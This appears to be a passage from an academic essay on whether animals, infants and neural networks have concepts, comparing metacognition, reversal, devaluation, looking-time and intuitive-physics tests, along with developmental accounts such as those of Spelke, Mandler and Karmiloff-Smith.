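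The fruit sorter's training also reduces its errors, but doesn't meet the second condition. Training measures those errors by comparing the sorter's outputs with labels from a person who had already judged the fruit. Once training ends, nothing in the machine registers an error when a red ball goes down the ripe chute. Even if the training procedure were counted as part of the system, the larger system would still depend on someone else to say which fruit was ripe.

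Someone who learns from other people can still detect her own errors. The child who learned about ripe fruit from her father can later judge that a pear is ripe, bite into it and, by comparing what she finds with her judgement, discover that she was wrong. A sorting robot that predicted how a fruit would feel, squeezed it and used the difference between the prediction and the result to improve would come closer to Allen's criterion than the fruit sorter does, even if it learned by the same kind of calculation.

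Reinforcement learning often compares an expected reward with the reward received. If an animal expects 0.6 units of juice from pressing a button and gets 1, the reward prediction error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the expectation rises to 0.8. Some dopamine-releasing brain cells behave much as if they signalled this difference. Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals Are Meta-Representational* that the signal is about another representation, because it indicates that the expectation was too low. He considers this a nonconceptual form of metarepresentation, since the animal needs no concept of an expectation or of a mistake.

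In *Explicit Nonconceptual Metacognition*, Peter Carruthers criticises Shea's proposal and thinks that assessments of whether mental effort is worthwhile are better examples. On a simpler reading, the error signal represents the juice as 0.4 better than usual. That content is about the world, not a state of the animal, and would be enough to guide learning. Shea can reply that "usual" means what the animal had represented, so the simpler reading leaves out what the signal corrects. Even if Shea is right, the signal would show that a system can register errors without concepts, which weakens Allen's claim that only a concept can explain error detection.

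### Declining to answer

Metacognition is monitoring one's own mental states. An animal can be very good at a perceptual task without it (Comstock, 2019), so researchers look for it by giving animals a way to avoid a test they are likely to fail.

Crystal (2019) describes an experiment in which rats judged whether a sound was short or long. A correct answer earned six pellets and a wrong one earned nothing, but on some trials a rat could decline the test and take three pellets. The rats declined more often when the durations were hard to tell apart. On difficult trials, they were also less accurate when they had to take the test than when they chose to. A rat that guessed would earn three pellets on average, the same as for declining, so it had little reason to decline unless it was unsure or preferred a guaranteed reward.

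Smith, Beran and colleagues report in *Animal Metacognition* that researchers have tried such tests on apes, monkeys, a dolphin, pigeons and rats, but that simple associations could explain the results of some designs. A rat might learn that sounds of medium length bring little reward and treat "decline" as the response to them. It would then sort sounds into three groups without monitoring anything.

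The fruit sorter can produce the same pattern if the grower adds a third chute for outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose it sorts nine of ten easy fruits correctly, and six of ten fruits in that middle range. Its accuracy is 75% when it has to sort all 20, and 90% when it can send the middle-range fruits to the third chute. A better test would give the animal a new kind of judgment and check whether it declined the hard trials from the start, before it could learn which ones earned fewer rewards.

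Measures of confidence in networks raise the same problem. A classifier's highest score can serve as a measure of confidence, but in 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of the time were often overconfident. If the fruit sorter's output is a probability, it gives a 95% probability of unripe fruit when the belt is empty, and it doesn't indicate whether the question of ripeness applies.

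In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used a more direct method, training language models to estimate whether their own answers would be correct. The estimates were useful, though less reliable on new kinds of question. This is closer to Allen's second condition, but a model could make good estimates by recognising the kinds of question that most models get wrong. Researchers could test whether a model monitors its own state by changing whether it can answer a question, without changing the question itself, and checking whether its estimate changes too.

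### Reversing the rules and spoiling the reward

Shea expects a concept to connect many kinds of information, and Camp expects a thinker to be able to use a concept when the thing it represents is absent. Two older tests from animal psychology are relevant to both ideas.

In reversal learning, a response that used to earn a reward stops earning it and the opposite response starts to. William Vaughan reported such an experiment in 1988. He divided photographs of trees into two arbitrary sets, rewarded pigeons for pecking at one set, and repeatedly swapped which set earned the reward. The pigeons eventually learned to switch their responses to a whole set after seeing only a few of its photographs. No visible feature distinguished the sets, so the pigeons must have linked the members of each set by something other than resemblance.

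A network can also seem to extend a reversal. If the label of the original fruit sorter's first fruit changes from 1 to 0, one training step at a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the output for another ripe fruit, at (0.8, 0.6), from 0.80 to 0.64, because the two fruits are similar and the sorter applies the same weights to both. But the step also lowers the output for the unripe fruit at (0.2, 0.4) from 0.20 to 0.12, when a full reversal would raise it. The step therefore moves the sorter away from "ripe" for both fruits instead of swapping its answers.

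Some networks can switch their choices without changing their weights. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many reward tasks. Such a network could adapt its choices with its weights fixed because its activity kept track of recent rewards. It can therefore pass a reversal test, but long practice with changing rewards could produce a special routine for following them that is unconnected to anything else the network does.

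Devaluation tests show whether an animal takes account of the result of its action. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness. During the test the lever produced no pellets, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that the result was now unpleasant. They still pressed less than rats whose pellets had kept their value. In later experiments, rats with much more practice kept pressing, as if the action had become a habit.

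A machine that stored only "pressing is worth 0.8" would have to press again before it could update that value. A machine that stored "pressing gives a pellet with probability 0.8" and "a pellet is worth 1" could multiply the two numbers, so if illness reduced the pellet's value to 0, the value of pressing would fall to 0 at once. Engineers can build reinforcement learning systems of either type. The second type would pass the test, although multiplying two stored numbers is not general-purpose thought. The fruit sorter would fail, because if ripe fruit became worthless, it would keep filling the ripe chute until someone changed the labels or the machine.

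### Misleading passes and failures

A network may do well on a test because its training data already contained that test. Language models are trained on descriptions of many psychological experiments, and, as Lepori and colleagues note, opaque training data makes it hard to tell generalisation from memorisation. Newly made objects and nonsense names help, but a model may still respond to a familiar format. Researchers can also change the format or use a relation that hasn't appeared in published tests.

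A network can also pass a test by using a shortcut. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that a network could learn the same-different task by describing each of two objects and then comparing the descriptions. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reports a method that solved many such puzzles after only 20 training images by analysing each picture as a sum of waves. Repeated shapes leave peaks in the strengths of the waves, so the method can detect repetition without describing either object. The method does respond to sameness in these pictures, but it might fail for two photographs of the same cup from different angles.

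An animal or network can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. Asking the models to think step by step raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini chose the pattern from 32% to 83%, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 43% to 100%. *SpatialSim* reports that the early image networks also improved when they received each shape as a separate input, which suggests that they had trouble separating the objects. A pigeon that failed with photographs of people might likewise do better with real people.

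Changing a test's format can also change which ability it measures. Minegishi and colleagues found that the components a model used to choose the pattern directly weren't needed when it reasoned in words. Brandom would be more interested in those written steps than in any peck or button press, since they look like reasons. He would still want to know whether the model would give up its answer if someone refuted one of the steps.

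The table shows how each result bears on the accounts, assuming that the researchers have ruled out these alternatives.

| Result | Sorting account | Allen | Evans and Camp | Shea | Brandom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts new photographs correctly | Shows a concept | Meets the first condition | Little evidence | Little evidence | No evidence |
| Recognises sameness in new kinds of object | Shows a concept of sameness | Meets the first condition | Some evidence, because the relation applies to many things | Weak evidence, unless other reasoning can use the result | No evidence |
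| Matches new relations and uses them in other tasks | More than it requires | Meets the first condition | Strong evidence, if the relations combine widely | Some evidence | Relevant only if the subject can also give and assess reasons |
| Declines hard trials in an unfamiliar task | Not required | Evidence for the second condition | Little evidence | Some evidence, if the same signal guides many tasks | No evidence |
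| Finds its own errors and improves as a result | Not required | Meets the second and third conditions | Evidence for Camp, if it compares its response with something absent | Some evidence | Relevant if the subject withdraws a claim for a reason |
| Extends a reversal to untested members of an arbitrary set | Not required | Little evidence | Some evidence that the members share a reusable representation | Some evidence | No evidence |
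| Stops working for a spoiled reward without trying it again | Not required | Little evidence | Evidence for Camp's use of representations in the absence of their objects | Some evidence, because knowledge and value combine | No evidence |

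## Developmental tests for infants and for networks during training

Developmental studies follow an ability from its beginnings, whereas a rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets shows only what it can do now. If babies gain one ability months before another, the first doesn't depend on the second. So if babies represent solid objects before they can recombine those representations, the early states are nonconceptual by Evans's and Camp's standards.

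The order in which abilities appear doesn't show that the early states have content, or that their content changes later. On Heck's state view, a child could keep the same content and learn to do more with it. An ability can also seem to arrive late because the test for it is too hard. Networks are easier to follow in one respect, since researchers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and test each one.

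### A screen that swings through a box

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't lift a cloth to find a toy they have just seen someone hide. He concluded that an object stops existing for them when they can no longer see it. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, introduced a test that requires no reaching. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used it with younger babies:

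1. A baby watches a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, usually until she looks at it for only half as long as she did at first. Psychologists call this decline habituation.
2. An experimenter puts a box behind the screen, where the baby can see it while the screen lies flat.
3. In the possible event, the screen rises, hides the box, and stops at 112 degrees, where it would touch the box.
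4. In the impossible event, the screen swings through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. (A second experimenter secretly lowers the box out of the way.)
5. Observers who can't see the events time how long the baby looks at each one.

A control group saw the same two movements with no box. The average looking times, in seconds, were:

| Group | Full swing | Short swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, with box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
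| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, with box, quick to habituate | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, with box, slow to habituate | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The babies had already watched the full swing until most of them lost interest, so the short swing was newer to them. They still looked longer at the full swing, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

The evidence from the younger babies is weaker. As a group they showed no reliable difference, and Baillargeon divided them by speed of habituation only after noticing two patterns in the results. Dividing a group after seeing the results can make chance variation look like a real effect. But a repeat of the experiment with 24 more babies and a Mr Potato Head toy gave the same split between fast and slow habituators.

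### Thought, tracking or novelty

Elizabeth Spelke interprets results like these in terms of concepts. In 1985 she proposed that babies are born with a conception of objects as bounded things that exist and move continuously. She later argued that this conception belongs to thought rather than perception, partly because it isn't tied to one sense. She and Arlette Streri had four-month-olds hold a ring in each hand under a cloth. The babies seemed to work out from the way the rings moved whether they were holding one object or two, much as they would by sight.

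On the nonconceptual reading, the baby represents something solid behind the screen, but only as part of a system for keeping track of objects. Tyler Burge, for example, counts this sort of tracking as perception. The looking times fit both readings because they don't show what else a baby can do with the representation. Young babies also fail to search under a cloth, which seems to favour the nonconceptual reading, but Baillargeon suggests that they can't yet combine two actions, such as pulling the cloth away and then grasping the toy. Reaching in the dark takes only one action, and Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts reported in 1986 that five-month-olds reached towards the place where they had last seen an object. This is a second use of the representation, but it is still far from the free recombination that Evans had in mind.

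A more sceptical reading explains the looking times without assuming that babies represent hidden objects. Babies usually prefer new things, but they may prefer familiar ones that they haven't finished taking in. They may therefore have looked longer at the full swing because it was familiar. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested this by habituating each of 36 babies to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a short swing up to a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. They then showed every baby all three, plus a short swing with no block. If impossibility attracts attention, babies should look longer at the impossible event whichever event they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined the looking times.

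This explanation fits the 1987 results less well. The babies who habituated slowly had presumably taken in less, so they should have preferred the familiar swing more strongly, yet only those who habituated quickly looked longer at it. A critic could reply that the box was new to all the babies and changed how much they had to take in. The drawbridge experiment is therefore disputed evidence that babies represent hidden objects, and even weaker evidence that they have a concept of a hidden object.

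### Networks that watch videos

A network has no gaze to time, but researchers can measure how badly it predicts what happens next. They show it two matching videos, one possible and one impossible, and calculate

S = E(impossible) − E(possible),

where E is the average prediction error. If S is positive, the network counts as more "surprised" by the impossible video and passes that pair. Guessing would pass half of them.

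Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting its own internal representation of missing parts of videos instead of their pixels. V-JEPA was correct on 98% of the pairs in a test called IntPhys, 66% in a second test and 62% in a third, while untrained copies were close to chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on IntPhys. The researchers concluded that a system can learn intuitive physics without innate knowledge of objects.

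That conclusion needs two qualifications. During training, the network processed each of the 128 hours of video about 2,000 times, for a total equivalent to 30 years. Also, the drawbridge experiment depends on solidity, the principle that one solid object can't pass through another, and V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on this principle.

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), in which each scene has four videos. For example, a ball rolls along a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is possible only without the brick, so a network can't pass by favouring one kind of movement.

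| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering in words | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

Training on what children see didn't close the gap. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and three comparison networks scored between 52% and 54%. The researchers suggest that babies may also need to connect what they see with their own movements.

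Classifiers trained on a video network's internal states, called probes, can detect impossible videos slightly better than the network's prediction error does. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes on several networks had accuracies of about 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2. But a score in this range may have little to do with physics. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used image networks never trained on video. They treated each network's states for successive frames as points on a path and measured how irregular the path was. With a single network, this measure identified the impossible video in 58.8% to 61.7% of pairs, about as well as V-JEPA 2. The researchers don't claim that these image networks represent physics.

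### What the surprise is about

A network's error may depend on how something moves and not on whether the movement is possible, which closely parallels the novelty objection to the drawbridge experiment. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on a sphere that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is possible only with the platform there, and falling further only without it. In both settings, V-JEPA 2 made larger errors on average when the sphere stopped. It would therefore seem to understand the physics if tested only with the opening, and to misunderstand it if tested only with the platform.

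The prediction error can also come from parts of the video unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error both across whole videos and only where and when the violation became visible. They trained a V-JEPA network on video from cameras worn by babies and young children, and tested an early checkpoint on 150 pairs of videos. The network passed 47 pairs on both measures, 24 only on the local measure, 19 only on the whole-video measure, and 60 on neither. The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs.

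Oddly, agreement between the measures fell during training and then recovered. They agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% at step 12,000 and 89% again at the end. On the pairs that the network passed by both measures, the local difference in error grew, which could suggest increasing confidence. Yet the network's accuracy on this test was still close to 50% when training ended. A researcher who tracked only the growing difference in error could have mistaken it for a developing expectation about objects.

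These experiments show that a larger response to an impossible event is weak evidence of a representation of objects until researchers vary the movement and the setting separately. They don't show that babies' looking is equally misleading, because babies can also reach, search and play.

### Cats, dogs and a small autoencoder

Looking times can also show how babies sort things. In the early 1990s Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and colleagues showed three- and four-month-olds photographs of a series of cats. The babies then looked longer at a dog than at a cat they hadn't seen before, so they seemed to have formed a category of cats that excluded dogs. But babies who had first seen a series of dogs didn't look longer at a new cat than at a new dog, so their category of dogs included cats.

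Denis Mareschal, Robert French and Quinn reproduced this asymmetry in 2000 with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. Theirs received ten measurements from each photograph, such as the length of the animal's ears and legs, and had to pass them through a layer of only eight hidden units. Its error was

E = (x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₁₀ − y₁₀)²,

where the xs are the measurements and the ys are the network's reproductions of them. The researchers treated a large error as the equivalent of a long look, on the idea that a baby keeps looking until she has built up an adequate internal copy of what she sees.

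The dogs in the photographs varied more than the cats, and their measurements covered most of the cats' range. Suppose the cats' noses were between 3 and 5 units long and the dogs' between 2 and 9. A network trained on the cats was never trained on a nose of 8, so it makes large errors on many dogs. A network trained on the dogs can already reproduce a nose of 4, so its error on a cat isn't unusually large.

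If this explanation is right, changing the photographs should change the babies' categories. French, Mareschal, Quinn and Martial Mermillod tested that prediction in work published in 2004. When the cats in the pictures varied more than the dogs and covered the dogs' range, the asymmetry reversed, both in the network and in babies of three to four months. It disappeared when neither animal's range covered the other's.

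So the babies could sort these pictures without any prior concept of cats or dogs. Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, note that behaviour in such tasks depends closely on the particular pictures and needn't draw on stored knowledge. The results show only that this test doesn't require a concept of a cat; babies may still have one. They also make it hard to say what the sorting states represent. "Cat" is a poor description of a category whose boundary moves when an experimenter picks different cats. "Like the ones I have just seen" fits better, but under that description a baby who responds to a cat as it did to the preceding dogs has made no mistake.

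### Broad categories before narrow ones

Jean Mandler thinks babies have a second kind of category, based on what things are rather than how they look. Her evidence comes mostly from tests with toys. From about seven months, babies treat toy animals as alike, and as different from toy vehicles, even when the animals look very different from one another. At this age they mostly ignore finer divisions. In one of her tests with older babies, an experimenter pretends to give a toy dog a drink, and the babies then offer a drink to other animals but not to vehicles.

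Mandler explains this with image-schemas, which are simple representations of things like containment and self-motion. A dog and a bird move in different ways, but both start moving without a push. On her account, babies form their first concept of an animal when they notice that things that move by themselves also tend to react to other things from a distance. She takes perceptual and conceptual knowledge to be different in kind.

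The results of the toy experiments could have a perceptual explanation. David Rakison found that 12-month-olds grouped toys by whether they had legs or wheels, treating a cow on wheels like a vehicle. Sabina Pauen used toy animals and furniture with similar legs, and gave the furniture knobs identical to the animals' eyes. Her 11-month-olds still told the two groups apart. As Rogers and McClelland point out, Rakison put two very noticeable features in conflict with the toys' other features, while Pauen removed such differences. A baby could use legs and wheels when they distinguish the toys and otherwise rely on other knowledge.

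Rogers and McClelland offer a different explanation of why broad categories come first. Their network, which David Rumelhart designed, receives the name of a thing and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and learns to produce the right completions, in this case "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". During training, its internal states for animals separate from those for plants before its states for birds separate from those for fish. The network learns in this order even though it is given no image-schemas and no instruction to begin with broad categories.

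A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a network has to learn about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. The strength of a distinction can be worked out as follows:

1. Write the distinction between animals and plants as the numbers ½, ½, −½ and −½ for the four items.
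2. For each property, add up the numbers of the items that have it. This gives 1 for moving, −1 for roots, ½ each for flying and swimming, −½ each for bark and petals, and 0 for growing.
3. Square these sums and add them, which gives 3. The strength is the square root, about 1.73.
4. For the distinction between canary and salmon, the numbers are 0.71, −0.71, 0 and 0. The same steps give a strength of 1, because only flying and swimming contribute.

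In 2019 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer and small starting weights, the time needed to learn a distinction is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. The network would therefore separate animals from plants in about 58% of the time it needs to separate the canary from the salmon. It learns each distinction slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so an unchanging learning rule can produce what looks like a sudden new stage.

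This result is good evidence that learning broad distinctions before narrow ones doesn't require innate concepts or two kinds of knowledge. It is weaker evidence about where concepts come from, because the researchers gave the network a separate input for each thing and a separate output for each property, whereas babies have to pick out a canary and notice that it moves by itself. Mandler could say that image-schemas let babies do this, and Rogers and McClelland accept that their principles can't rule out other influences.

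The order in which babies make broad and narrow distinctions also depends on the test. Babies could tell cats from dogs in photographs at three or four months, but in experiments with toys they made such narrow distinctions later than broad ones. Mandler attributes this to two kinds of knowledge, but the photograph experiments may measure what babies learn within a few minutes, while the toy experiments measure what they have learned over months.

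### Knowledge that becomes available for other tasks

The British psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described a change that comes after a child has mastered a skill. She called it representational redescription. In McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, the account has three main phases:

1. The child acquires a skill but can use the knowledge behind it only for that skill. A French child says *un mouchoir* correctly, both for "a handkerchief" and for "one handkerchief".
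2. The child begins to compare the things she can do, and may make new mistakes. She might say *un de mouchoir* when she means one handkerchief and not two.
3. The mistakes disappear. She speaks as she did in the first phase, but she can now use the knowledge for other purposes, such as planning how to refer to things throughout a story.

Karmiloff-Smith thought that success, not failure, sets off this process, and that it happens separately in each area of knowledge instead of at a fixed age. Children behave the same way in the first and third phases, so correct speech alone doesn't show which one a child has reached.

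She also asked children to draw a house or a man that couldn't exist. Children of about five tended to change the shape or leave parts out, while those of about nine might add wings to a house. This difference suggests that recombination develops with age, though it may partly reflect what the younger children thought she wanted. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson reported in 1997 that much younger children could draw a man with two heads after seeing an example.

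In 1993 Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that the neural networks of the time got only as far as the first phase. In people, they argued, redescription began at what was "the endpoint of learning in a connectionist network". One network they discussed was McClelland's model of children judging which side of a balance will go down. If three weights hang at distance 2 on the left and two weights at distance 4 on the right, the right side goes down, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2. Young children choose the left because it has more weights, and only later take distance into account. The network went through the same change, but it couldn't use what it had learned about weight and distance for anything else.

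Researchers have since tried to build the missing step. Axel Cleeremans and colleagues added a second network that takes in the first network's states and learns to bet on whether it is right. McClelland describes a system that he and Andrew Lampinen published in 2020, in which a pattern of activation sets the weights of another network. The pattern works a little like a description of a skill, and other networks can transform it. The system learned to turn patterns for winning some games into patterns for losing them, and could then do this for games it hadn't practised losing. McClelland admits that Lampinen arranged this step from outside the system, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought children do it for themselves.

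Some recent language models have come closer without any such arrangement. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use this to answer other questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. In both cases, what a model learned for one task became available for others.

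Neither result matches all of Karmiloff-Smith's account. The models already had a great deal of verbal knowledge, so the new learning may just have connected with it. The main results also come from models after this training, so they don't show that mastery came first or that a period of new mistakes followed. Grokking, the sudden move from memorised answers to a general rule, better fits the idea that change follows success, since the network already gets its training examples right when the change begins. But the network still uses the new rule only for the old task. There is evidence for parts of redescription in networks, but not yet for the whole sequence in one network.

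### What each view predicts

| View | Expected pattern | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelke: babies have a concept of objects from the start | One representation guides looking, reaching and search as soon as the baby can manage the actions | Expectations that affect looking but nothing else, even when the action is easy |
| Early object representations are nonconceptual | Babies track objects first, and recombine what they represent later | Wide recombination as early as tracking |
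| Bogartz and colleagues: novelty and familiarity determine looking | Looking depends on what the baby has already seen | Longer looks at impossible events whatever the baby saw first |
| Mandler: two kinds of category | Broad categories by kind appear alongside narrower ones by appearance | Failure on toy tests whenever simple visual cues are missing |
| Rogers and McClelland: gradual learning | Broad distinctions come first where many properties vary together | Narrow distinctions first, although the child's experience favours broad ones |
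| Karmiloff-Smith: redescription | Mastery, then wider use, often with new mistakes in between | Wider use before mastery |

Even a network that went through a child's stages in the right order might not represent what the child does. The order comes from the pattern in the data, and data about many different subjects can have the same pattern. If the four items in the canary and oak calculation were machine parts and the seven properties were suppliers, the results would be the same, and the network would go through identical stages while learning nothing about living things.

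The same stage can also have different causes. The balance network may rely on weight first because weight was the better predictor in its training examples, whereas a child may do so because she finds weights easier to notice or count. Both then give the same wrong answer about the three weights and the two, so the answer doesn't reveal the cause.

Checkpoints allow a more direct comparison than stages do. A researcher could find the state that a network uses for its early sorting, follow it through training, and disrupt it at each checkpoint to see which tasks the network then does worse. If the same state later supported new tasks, the network would be reusing an early discrimination, as redescription requires. If the new tasks relied on a different state, the early one would be as limited as before, however closely the network's behaviour resembled a child's. Neither finding would settle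 what the early state represented. On a theory like Shea's, that depends on what explained the network's success at the time, which later use can't change.
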